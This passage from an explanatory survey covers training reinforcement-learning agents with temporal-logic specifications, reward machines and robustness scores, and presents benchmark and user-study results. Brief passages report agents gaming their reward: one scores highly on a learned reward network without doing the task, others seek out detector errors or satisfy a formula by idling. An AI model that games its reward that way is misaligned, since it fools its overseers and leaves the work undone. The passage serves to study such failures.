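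Tasks that never end, such as patrolling, need more care. Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors, γ_B in accepting states and γ everywhere else, and pay 1 − γ_B for each visit to an accepting state. A run that stays in accepting states for ever then collects

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

A patrol that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every tenth step satisfies its formula with certainty, but its value is only 0.10 if γ and γ_B are both 0.99. If γ rises to 0.9999 while γ_B stays at 0.99, the value rises to 0.92. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as γ approaches 1, the value of a policy approaches the probability that it satisfies the formula, provided that 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − γ_B. They also prove that some γ below 1 is close enough for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula to have the highest value. How close γ has to be depends on the environment,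 which the designer may not know.

For some formulas, such as F G a ∨ F G b, the agent also has to guess. This formula requires either a or b to hold permanently from some moment on, and the agent can't tell from any finite part of a run that this moment has come. The product therefore includes extra actions that change only the automaton's state, which the agent uses to commit to "a from now on" or "b from now on". It can't take back a wrong commitment within the same training run, but it can choose differently in the next one.

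The product can become very large. For a robot that must visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton needs a state for each set of rooms already visited, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Twenty rooms take more than a million. Rewards are also rare, since a robot that explores at random may make thousands of moves before it completes the task once. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) uses the automaton to direct the search. The method counts how many transitions each automaton state is from acceptance, after deleting transitions the robot could never trigger, such as one that requires it to be at the dock and in the lab at once. In the parcel automaton, wait-0 is then two transitions away and free-1 is one.

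Most of the time the robot takes the action that currently looks best. When it explores, it sometimes acts at random and sometimes takes the action most likely to reduce that count, according to a rough model of the environment that it learns as it goes. Exploring this way leaves the rewards unchanged, so it can't change which policy is best, whereas hand-made bonuses for subtasks can. Kantaros and Wang report that their method learned from fewer trials than several standard ways of exploring, and that the advantage grew with the size of the product.

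### Reward machines

A designer can also write the automaton directly. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well have access to its structure. A reward machine is an automaton that reads labels and gives out rewards. In the main example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to another when the agent gets the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the attempt with no reward.

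Reward machines can grade outcomes, which a single LTL formula can't. A machine for the parcel task could give 1 point for a delivery made after the cleaners have left and 0.8 for one made by taking the detour. A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward, and machines with more states can express any reward that depends on history in a way finite memory can track. Reward machines can't count without limit, so they can't give a bonus whenever the robot has made exactly as many deliveries as collections, however many that is.

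Knowing the machine lets an agent learn more from each step. Suppose the agent arrives at the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner on the product learns only that going to the office without coffee earns nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also computes what the same move would have earned in every other state of the machine, so the agent also learns how to reach the office once it has coffee. They prove that the method still finds an optimal policy when the agent keeps its estimates in a table.

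The gain depends on how the designer defines the labels. In the coffee example, "office" is true whenever the agent is in the office. The parcel label l is true only when the robot delivers something, so the robot would learn nothing about delivering from an empty-handed trip to the lab. Splitting l into "in the lab" and "carrying the parcel" wouldn't help if the task still required both.

Another of their methods learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This method learns quickly but can settle on a poor solution, because each lower-level policy is trained only to complete its own transition. For example, the agent walks to the nearest coffee machine even if a slightly more distant one is on the way to the office.

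*Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) surveys extensions of reward machines. Some variants handle random outcomes, such as a coffee machine that produces undrinkable coffee 10% of the time. Others divide a team's task among several agents, or arrange machines in a hierarchy so that one can call another. Several methods infer the machine from the agent's experience so that the designer doesn't have to write it, but they usually assume that the labels contain no errors.

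In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) combine hand-written reward machines with formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which deals with measured quantities and explicit time intervals. They object that translating a whole formula into a machine typically produces a large automaton in which people can no longer recognise the task, so they keep the machine small and use formulas only for the events that trigger its transitions. An event could be that a car has kept at least 10 metres from the next one for the past two seconds.

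STL also measures the margin by which a signal satisfies a formula. If the car has to stay more than 10 metres away and the gap is 12 metres, the margin is 2. For "always", the margin is the smallest value over the interval. The agent receives these margins as part of its input, so it can tell a near miss from a failure by a wide margin. A formula can also describe an agent that is stuck, for instance one that has hardly moved for some time, and the machine can end the attempt when that formula is satisfied. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues applied the design to a grid world with a key and a door, to balancing a pole on a cart, and to simulated motorway driving.

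### SPECTRL

Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani designed a smaller language, SPECTRL, specifically for reinforcement learning tasks. It looks more like a program than LTL does. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) explains its main clauses:

- "achieve b" requires the agent to reach a state in which b is true.
- "φ ensuring b" requires it to carry out φ while visiting only states in which b is true.
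- "φ₁; φ₂" requires it to carry out φ₁ and then φ₂.

A further clause, "φ₁ or φ₂", accepts either. In this language the parcel task could be

(achieve p; achieve l) ensuring (¬c ∨ g)

Like weak until, this accepts the runs "cleaners leave" and "detour" and rejects "shortcut". It also forbids the robot from driving among cleaners who have come back from lunch, at least until it has delivered the parcel. Writing it doesn't require choosing between two kinds of "until".

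The smaller language has drawbacks. SPECTRL has no clause for "and", so someone who wants two errands done in either order has to write out both orders as alternatives. Tasks must also end, so SPECTRL can't specify patrolling forever. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* proves that SPECTRL can express any task whose outcome depends only on a fixed number of opening steps. But the proof works by spelling out runs step by step, so it doesn't show that the resulting specifications would be short enough to write or read.

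In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), a compiler turns a SPECTRL specification into a task monitor. *DistSPECTRL* (2022), which adapts the language for teams of agents, describes the monitor as an automaton that records which parts of the task are complete. The policy takes the monitor's state as an input, as it does on a product MDP. The monitor also gives partial rewards for progress, so the agent can earn reward before it first completes the whole task.

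Later methods make more use of the order of the subtasks. Every SPECTRL specification corresponds to a graph without loops, in which each arrow stands for a subtask. A run satisfies the specification exactly when it follows a path from the start of the graph to an end point, so an agent can learn one policy per arrow and look for a path that works. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) takes this approach and tries to spend as few trials as possible on subtasks that don't help complete the task. Separate policies have the same weakness as the walk to the nearest coffee machine, because each ignores the subtasks that follow. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) addresses this by making the policy for each subtask depend on the subtasks still to come.

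### Agents that follow formulas they have not seen

A more ambitious aim than retraining for each new task is to train one policy that takes the formula as an input and can carry out formulas that never came up in training. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark paper, compares six such methods, which differ mostly in how they present the formula to the policy.

The earliest of them, LTL2Action from 2021, feeds the policy the formula's syntax tree, which shows how the operators nest. As the agent makes progress, a program rewrites the formula to keep only what remains to be done. After the pick-up, for example, F(p ∧ F l) becomes F l. The policy then has to infer from the tree what to do next.

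DeepLTL (2025) builds the automaton first and gives the policy a route through it to acceptance. Each step on the route names something to reach and something to avoid. For the parcel task, a route would be to reach p and then g, avoiding the corridor in both steps, and then to reach l with nothing to avoid. StructLTL (2026) is similar but describes each step with a small logical formula, which can express combinations of propositions. SemLTL (2026) uses an automaton whose states carry information about the rest of the task.

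Two methods show the policy only the next step of the task. GCRL-LTL (2023) gives the policy one proposition at a time as its goal. GenZ-LTL (2025) gives it one pair at a time, consisting of what to reach and what to avoid, and also simplifies what the agent senses. The policy receives one reading for whatever it should reach and one for whatever it should avoid, instead of separate readings for red, green and blue zones. Someone must design this simplification by hand for each environment.

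Jackermeier and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated environments:

- LetterWorld is a grid of 7 by 7 squares, some marked with letters.
- ZoneEnv has a robot that drives among coloured zones, with 69 sensor readings and two continuous controls.
- FrankaZoneEnv has 72 readings and six continuous controls.
- Warehouse adds handling objects to driving.

For each method and environment, ten policies were trained from different random starting points, and each policy was run 512 times on every test formula. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on tasks that have an end.

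| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | FrankaZoneEnv | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42 | 43 | 4 | 34 |
| GCRL-LTL | 94 | 93 | 55 | – |
| DeepLTL | 87 | 92 | 51 | 80 |
| SemLTL | 79 | 83 | 51 | 83 |
| StructLTL | 90 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified sensing | 99 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full sensing | 93 | 96 | 45 | 84 |

A dash means the method doesn't work in that environment. The middling scores in FrankaZoneEnv are uncertain, with a margin of 27 points either way for GCRL-LTL, but StructLTL's lead there is clear. The formulas that make the agent commit to a guess are those that require reaching a condition and then maintaining it forever. StructLTL also did best on these tasks, and GCRL-LTL did very badly.

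The benchmark shares authors with DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL, so its comparison isn't independent. However, its versions of all six methods had success rates within 1.1 percentage points of those from the original code in ZoneEnv. Its software also makes the comparison much faster to repeat. Training ten DeepLTL policies in ZoneEnv took 8.2 minutes, compared with 14 hours using the original code.

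### Looking ahead, and larger vocabularies

GenZ-LTL has near-perfect scores, but Jackermeier and colleagues exposed a weakness with a simple test. The agent must first step onto one of two one-way conveyor belts, and it can't get off. Both belts pass the same subgoals in the same order, but only one leads to the last subgoal. An agent that considers only the next subgoal has no reason to prefer either belt. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, as one would expect if they always took the same belt. The methods that receive the whole task generally kept high success rates with sequences of up to 32 subgoals. This is little evidence of how they would do in hard environments, because the agent here makes only one real decision, at the first step.

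A more demanding test used a version of ZoneEnv in which entering a purple zone removes all the green ones. An agent that will need a green zone later must avoid purple ones now, even though its current subgoal doesn't mention them. StructLTL succeeded in 92.7% of runs and DeepLTL in 83.6%, compared with 70.0% for GenZ-LTL and 66.9% for GCRL-LTL. SemLTL receives the whole task but reached only 67.5%, so giving a policy the information it needs does not guarantee that it learns to use it.

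The number of atomic propositions is a tighter limit. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in FrankaZoneEnv with more and more propositions, but tested them only on tasks that used the first eight. Every method got worse except GenZ-LTL with simplified sensing, whose policy input doesn't change when a zone is added. StructLTL was the best of the others with up to nine propositions, then declined sharply. By eleven propositions, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full sensing had lost most of their success.

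The agent has to learn which sensor readings correspond to each proposition. For methods that plan ahead, the number of possible sequences of propositions also grows exponentially with sequence length. Even at length three, there are 8³ = 512 sequences for eight propositions and 1,331 for eleven. One recent approach replaces separate propositions with statements that take a number, so what the agent learns about one distance or position can carry over to another.

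A vocabulary of about ten propositions would cover the parcel task, which needs four, but would hardly cover a building's rooms, people and equipment. The benchmark's labelling function also reads whether each proposition is true from the simulator's internal state and is always right, so the agents never have to find this out themselves.

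## Where temporal-logic specifications are too rigid

Training on a formula spares the designer from tuning penalties, but temporal logic can be too rigid for some tasks. A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, so a single violation after a million correct steps fails the whole run. A formula can also refer only to things that some detector can recognise. And because a formula applies exactly as written, an agent may be able to satisfy it by doing nothing, or may have no way to satisfy it.

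### A small chance of leaving the good state

Littman and colleagues illustrate all-or-nothing satisfaction with a second small environment. An agent starts in a state where g is true and chooses between two actions. Each action keeps the agent there with some probability and otherwise moves it to a state where g is false. The task is G g, "always g".

The formula G g requires the agent to stay in the good state forever. Let ε be the chance that an action leaves that state at any one step. The chance of still being there after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0, this is 1 for every n, so the agent is certain to satisfy the formula. If ε is 0.001, the chance is 0.37 after 1,000 steps and 0.00005 after 10,000. For any positive ε, however small, the chance falls towards 0 as n grows, so the probability of satisfying G g drops from 1 to 0 as soon as ε rises above 0.

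An agent cannot be sure from any finite number of trials that ε, the chance of a slip, is exactly 0. If ε is one in a million, there is still a 99% chance that 10,000 trials will include no slip. Littman and colleagues contrast this with discounted rewards, where a policy that is best in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is also nearly best in the real environment.

The formula also does not capture differences that most people would care about. Suppose one action violates g once in a million steps and another violates it every second step. Both satisfy G g with probability 0, so an agent that maximises this probability has no reason to prefer the safer one.

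### Why infinite-horizon formulas are not PAC-learnable

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that every LTL formula with an infinite horizon has this problem. A formula has a finite horizon if there is a number H such that the first H moments of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. For example, a ∧ X a requires a at moments 0 and 1, so its horizon is 2. "Eventually reach the goal" has an infinite horizon, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal yet may still do so. The parcel formula also has an infinite horizon, because it sets no deadline.

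PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user of a learning algorithm chooses a margin of error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC algorithm returns a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials it needs must grow at most polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. That number must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. By the theorem, an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it has a finite horizon.

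The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In the first, action a₁ moves the agent from the start to state h with probability p, and action a₂ moves it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second environment swaps the two actions. The task is F h, "eventually reach h". An agent is certain to succeed if it always takes the action that can lead to h, and never succeeds if it always takes the other.

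Until the agent has left the start at least once, both environments produce the same data. Whatever policy the algorithm picks from that data can be nearly optimal in only one of them, so in at least one environment it fails at least half the time. The chance that N trials show no move is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The overall chance of failure in that environment is therefore at least half of (1 − p)ᴺ, and keeping it to δ requires

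N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the algorithm needs at least 16 trials if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of trials is enough for every environment.

To extend the proof to other infinite-horizon formulas, Yang, Littman and Carbin show that each such formula has a trace that can repeat for any length of time without settling whether the formula is satisfied. They then label the two environments so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h. For a finite-horizon formula, the task reduces to collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms for that already exist.

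They also tested several existing methods, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 trials. For every p, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose to almost 100% with enough trials, but the number of trials needed to reach 90% grew steeply as p fell. So the methods work, but in an unfamiliar environment nobody can tell when they have had enough trials.

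Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that a reward function causes the same difficulty if the agent maximises its average reward over infinite time. Temporal logic is therefore not the source of the difficulty. Discounted rewards avoid it because they give the distant future almost no weight.

### Finite runs, discounting and operators that expire

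One remedy is to end every run after a fixed number of steps. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) uses a version of LTL for finite runs, in which G g requires g only until the run ends. Over 100 steps, an action with ε = 0.001 succeeds with probability 0.90 and one with ε = 0.1 almost never does, so the agent has a reason to choose the safer action.

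When runs are finite, the designer has to choose their length, and some formulas change meaning. G F a, for example, requires a to be true only at the last moment instead of infinitely often, so a patrolling robot could skip every visit but the last.

Discounting, as in the method by Bozkurt and colleagues, instead scores a run lower the longer the agent takes to satisfy the formula. The agent may then choose a fast plan that often fails over a slow, reliable one, as the parcel robot did with γ = 0.9.

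Littman and colleagues propose geometric LTL, whose operators expire at random. After each moment at which g is true, the operator in G g continues with probability μ and expires with probability 1 − μ. The agent satisfies the formula if the operator expires before g becomes false.

Let V be the probability of success from the good state. The operator expires at once with probability 1 − μ, and the agent has succeeded. Otherwise the agent takes another step. It stays in the good state with probability 1 − ε, which puts it back where it started, or it leaves and fails. So

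V = (1 − μ) + μ(1 − ε)V

V = (1 − μ) / (1 − μ + με)

The table compares this result for μ = 0.9 with ordinary LTL and with the expression in the paper.

| Chance of leaving, ε | Ordinary G g | Geometric LTL, as derived | Paper's expression, with ε for pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.526 | 0.500 |

The paper gives (1 − μ)/(1 − μ + pᵢ), but pᵢ in its diagram is the chance of staying in the good state. Under that definition, a perfectly safe action would succeed only 9% of the time. If pᵢ is meant to be the chance of leaving, the expression only lacks a factor of μ, which explains the small differences in the table. The paper then describes the dependence on ε as 1/(0.1 + ε), which omits the numerator and can be as large as 10. These mistakes don't affect the main argument, because the probability still changes gradually with ε. In the derived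 formula, an error of 0.001 in the estimate of ε changes the result by at most 0.009.

The drawback is that "always" now covers a limited time. With μ = 0.9, the operator lasts ten steps on average. A robot that is certain to leave the good state at step 100 would still satisfy the formula with probability 0.99997. "Eventually" changes too, since a delivery counts only if the operator hasn't expired by then. The chance that it counts is multiplied by μ with each step, so for a single delivery, geometric LTL amounts to discounting with γ = μ.

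### Guarantees since 2023

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition under which an agent can learn an objective. For any tolerance, there must be some H such that any two runs with the same first H steps get scores within that tolerance of each other. G g does not meet this condition, because two runs can agree for any number of steps and still score 1 and 0. Discounted rewards meet it. For example, if each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the score.

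"Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable" proves that discounted reward machines, geometric LTL, and the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues at fixed discount factors are all PAC-learnable, but under a definition that doesn't require the number of trials to grow only polynomially. The paper's general construction treats every history of H steps as a separate state, which makes more than 10¹⁹¹ histories for an environment with 200 states, four actions and 66 steps. Particular objectives may need far fewer trials, but the theorem gives little idea of how long training will take.

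Perez and colleagues keep the ordinary meaning of LTL but require one more fact about the environment, its recurrence time T. Every run in a finite environment ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which a run has, with high probability, visited every state in such a set twice, which is enough to tell how the run will behave forever.

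Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from trials. Until it has tried an action k times in a given state, it treats the action as guaranteeing success, which encourages the agent to explore. It stops when the policy that looks best uses only well-tested actions during the first T steps. The number of trials grows polynomially with T and the other quantities.

In one test, an agent had to keep visiting two squares of a small grid without getting stuck in a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. However, their settings guarantee only a 90% chance of finding a policy whose success probability is within 0.3 of the best possible. Their formula for k requires about 71 million trials of each action in each state, which they acknowledge may be far more than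 necessary.

The user also has to know T, or at least an upper limit on it. Perez and colleagues show how to calculate a limit from the smallest transition probability. In the grid, where that probability is 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps, but the true T is 19. The guarantee is therefore most useful to someone who already knows roughly how quickly the environment settles.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) instead drops any guarantee about the policy after a particular number of trials, which makes its results compatible with the 2021 theorem. It shows how to turn any LTL formula into a reward machine whose average reward is highest for the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. It also proves that an agent can learn such a policy in the limit.

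### Grading how strongly a formula holds

Signal temporal logic (STL) offers a different way to soften the all-or-nothing verdict. It gives each run a margin, called the robustness, that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Li, Ma and Belta use the same kind of score for their finite-run logic, which lacks STL's explicit time intervals.

| Formula | Robustness |
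|---|---|
| x < c | c − x |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| if φ then ψ | the same as for "not φ, or ψ" |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ during the run |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ during the run |

In Li, Ma and Belta's example, a quantity x must be between 5 and 10 at some moment, and its values are 11, 6 and 7. The margin at each moment is the smaller of 10 − x and x − 5, which gives −1, 1 and 2. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, so the robustness is 2. An agent can use this score as its reward and learn from a near miss, which a true-or-false result would not distinguish from any other failure.

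The policy with the highest average robustness isn't always the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one policy scores 5 half the time and −1 the other half, while another always scores 1. The first has the higher average, at 2, but violates the formula in half its runs. The score also depends on units, because scoring an "and" may mean comparing a margin in metres with one in degrees.

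Taking the largest or smallest value also makes learning harder, because small changes to the other values have no effect on the score. Li, Ma and Belta therefore replace "largest" with a smooth approximation:

(1/β) log( exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂) + … )

A larger β makes the approximation more accurate but less smooth. For the values −1, 1 and 2, it gives 2.35 with β = 1 and almost exactly 2 with β = 10. If β is too small, the score can have the wrong sign. Three values of −0.5, for example, give a score of 0.60 with β = 1, so a run that violates the formula would look like a success.

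### Words without a detector

Suppose the instruction had been "Take the parcel to the lab carefully". None of the propositions p, l, c and g expresses "carefully", and temporal operators can't add that meaning. The designer could define careful driving as keeping speed below half a metre per second and tilt below ten degrees. If the robot has suitable sensors, a formula can require both throughout the trip. But the robot could stay within both limits and still drag the parcel through a puddle.

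Robustness avoids a sharp difference between a tilt of 9.9 degrees and one of 10.1, but someone still has to decide that tilt is what matters.

The designer could instead add a proposition called "careful" and train a classifier on examples of careful and careless driving. The formula "always careful" then has an exact meaning, but only in terms of the classifier's output. The English word is still vague, and whoever labels the examples has to judge which driving counts as careful.

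Detectors also make mistakes, and with temporal operators a single mistake can change whether a whole run passes. Suppose the robot stays out of the corridor for 1,000 moments, and at each one the detector has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting that it is inside. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the automaton for "never enter the corridor" would reject most such runs. If the delivery detector wrongly reported success at the same rate, about 63% of equally long runs with no delivery would pass "eventually deliver". Training could make these false successes more common, because the agent would earn rewards for seeking out situations that fool the detector.

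### Learning the labels from data

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, note that nearly all research on training agents with formal languages uses hand-written labelling functions. They instead train a neural network on correctly labelled recordings to recognise when each proposition is true. A designer can then combine the propositions into any reward machine. The agent computes its own rewards from the network's labels, and the researchers score the final policy with the true labels.

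One of their two environments is an image-based grid of coloured shapes, and the other has a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. Their main comparison was a network that learned to predict each whole task's rewards directly, even though it was trained with advance knowledge of the test tasks. The table gives scores on five of the seven tasks.

| Task | Best recording | Learned labels | Learned whole-task rewards |
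|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Visit all six objects in a set colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

Learning the propositions separately helped because the agent could combine them in ways that the recordings rarely or never showed. In the robot environment, the agent trained on whole-task rewards learned to get high scores from its own reward network without doing the task, and it earned almost no reward under the true labels.

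Even with accurate labels, the agent scored 0 on all the robot tasks unless it got extra rewards for progress towards each proposition, because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box. Li, Klassen and colleagues used the same recordings to learn estimates of this progress.

The experiments provide little evidence about words like "carefully", because the propositions were about clear-cut facts, such as whether a drawer was open, and a hand-written program had labelled the recordings. Li, Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity in the propositions remains a concern.

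### Satisfying a formula by doing nothing

Even with perfect labels, a formula can accept behaviour that its author would consider useless. Suppose someone writes "Whenever you pick up the parcel, deliver it to the lab" as

G(p → F l)

A robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies this formula vacuously, because p is never true and so the robot never has to deliver anything. A listener would assume the speaker wants the robot to pick up the parcel, but the formula doesn't require it. Adding F p makes the pickup a requirement.

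An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the formula may do better by staying at the dock. If the lab is locked on 5% of days, a robot that collects the parcel satisfies G(p → F l) at most 95% of the time, while one that stays at the dock always satisfies it.

One way to detect vacuous satisfaction in a run is to replace F l with "false" and check the run again. If the run still satisfies the formula, the delivery clause made no difference. Vacuous satisfaction isn't always a fault. For example, G(c → g) allows the robot in the corridor only when the cleaners are gone. A robot that takes another route satisfies this formula vacuously and does what the author wanted.

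Robustness scores can strengthen the incentive to satisfy a rule by avoiding the situations it covers. Consider the rule "if a person is within 2 metres, drive slower than 0.5 metres per second". A robot that passes someone at a distance of 1 metre and a speed of 0.3 metres per second obeys the rule with a score of 0.2. A robot parked 10 metres from the nearest person scores 8, because it is 8 metres outside the range where the speed limit applies. Without a separate reward for deliveries, a robot trained on this score would learn to stay away from people and do no work.

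### Formulas that no run or no robot can satisfy

Some specifications are impossible to satisfy because they contradict themselves. Suppose the lab manager wants a cleaner to sign for the parcel, so the robot has to deliver it while the cleaners are still there: F(l ∧ ¬g). The safety officer allows deliveries only after the cleaners have gone: G(l → g). No trace satisfies both formulas, and a program can detect this conflict from the formulas alone.

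Other specifications are consistent but impossible to carry out in a particular place. If the corridor is the only way to the lab, no robot can satisfy

F(p ∧ F l) ∧ G ¬c

A program that checks only the formula will find no fault, because some traces satisfy it, such as one in which the robot is at the dock at one moment and in the lab at the next. The program would need a model of the building to find the problem.

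An agent can keep acting even when its formula is impossible to satisfy. Every policy then satisfies the formula with probability 0, so all policies count as equally good, including the harmful ones. The original parcel formula has this problem if the cleaners never leave. Strong until then rejects every run, so the robot has no reason to prefer the detour round the building to the shortcut past the cleaners. A single mistake has the same effect. Once the robot has entered the corridor too early, the automaton stays in its failure state, and the formula gives the robot no further reason to avoid the cleaners or deliver the parcel.

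Designers can deal with this by specifying which failures are worse than others. A reward machine can give a smaller reward for a second-best outcome instead of none. Robustness scores also rank violations. If a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from people, passing someone at 0.7 metres scores −0.3 and passing at 0.1 metres scores −0.9, so the robot still has a reason to stay as far away as it can when it can't obey the rule.

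## How well people read and write formal specifications

A designer must understand a formula to notice that an idle robot would satisfy it, or that no robot could. Researchers often assume this understanding. Many present formal specifications as a way to make a robot's behaviour "interpretable", meaning that people can tell from the specification what the robot will do.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable. Three cited social science in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. One formula from this literature includes the clause G[470,491](z < 1.69), which is true if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. If that clause holds, a second must hold too, and if it doesn't, a third must.

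### Error rates for reading and writing LTL

Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

The study team collected answers in four rounds over two years. In 2020, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions and answered one another's, which showed where people went wrong. The team put the most revealing questions into a test for 57 students on the next year's course. Then 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods (the mathematical specification and checking of systems), answered nine questions each from the same pool. Finally, 11 students thought aloud as they worked, so that the team could tell a slip from a mistaken belief.

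In the last three rounds, participants wrote formulas for English sentences, described formulas in English, and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. The questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports how other groups did on similar tasks. Two classes of British students and researchers at a symposium answered questions that contrasted LTL with a version for finite traces. American students of embedded systems took one test after reading a textbook and a harder one after a lecture. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in both studies.

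| Group | Judging traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | – | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | – | 15 | 28 |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | – | 24 | 47 |
| 22 British students, 2023 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| 24 researchers, 2023 | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before the lecture | 27 | 48 | 66 |
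| 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 20 | 39 | 63 |

The groups answered different questions, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But in every row, writing formulas produced the most errors, and even researchers got roughly three in ten wrong. For traces, the 2022 paper reports only how many answers showed each misconception. In the 2021 student round, 64 of 513 answers (12%) showed a misconception.

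Some of the errors came from ambiguity in the English. In the same round, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct for a reading that the researchers hadn't intended. For instance, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must be off first. Without those answers, the error rate would still be about 41%.

The lower error rates for describing formulas may overstate how well people understand them. Someone can correctly translate x U y as "x until y" without showing what they think "until" requires. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about traces partly for this reason.

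### Common misreadings

Most of the errors fit a short list of misconceptions. The table gives examples from the two studies and from a tutoring program developed from them. Here x and y stand for any two statements.

| Formula | Wrong reading | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| x U y | x may hold for ever without y ever happening | y has to happen |
| x U y | x must stop when y happens | x may continue |
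| x → X X X x | whenever x holds, it holds again three moments later | if x holds at moment 0, it holds at moment 3 |
| X X X x | x holds for the next three moments | x holds at moment 3 |
| G(x → y) | once x has held, y holds for ever | y holds at every moment when x does |
| F(x ∧ X G ¬x) | x holds at exactly one moment | x holds at least once and later stops for good |

The first mistake is confusing strong until with weak until. About half of the students in the 2021 round made it, as did nine of the eleven who thought aloud. Someone who makes this mistake would expect the parcel formula ¬c U g to accept the run "detour", in which the cleaners never leave.

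The other misreading of "x until y" is that x must stop being true when y happens. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". Under this misreading, the child would have to be eating a cookie at the moment the homework was finished, rather than just being allowed to.

When people wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out a G. The formula c → g requires the robot to keep out of the cleaners' way only at moment 0, while G(c → g) requires this at every moment.

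The last formula in the table was a common wrong answer for "The Red light is on in exactly one state". People who write it seem to assume that F refers to the first moment when the light is on, but F can refer to any such moment, so the light may have been on before. The correct formula is ¬x U (x ∧ X G ¬x). Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers in the 2022 study made this kind of mistake. It is also easy to make with the earlier formula F(kitchen ∧ F office).

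Another frequent error was an extra operator, as in G(red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly call this formula unsatisfiable. Under their definition of "until", any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because the left side of U doesn't have to hold if the right side holds immediately.

### Judging specifications for capture the flag

A person who checks a robot's specification has to think about every run it allows, which is harder than judging a single run. Siu and colleagues tested how well 62 adults could do this, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. In a grid version of capture the flag, the blue team had to bring a flag home without running into stationary red agents. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification, and had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could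 satisfy it or some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 specifications and earned extra money for correct answers.

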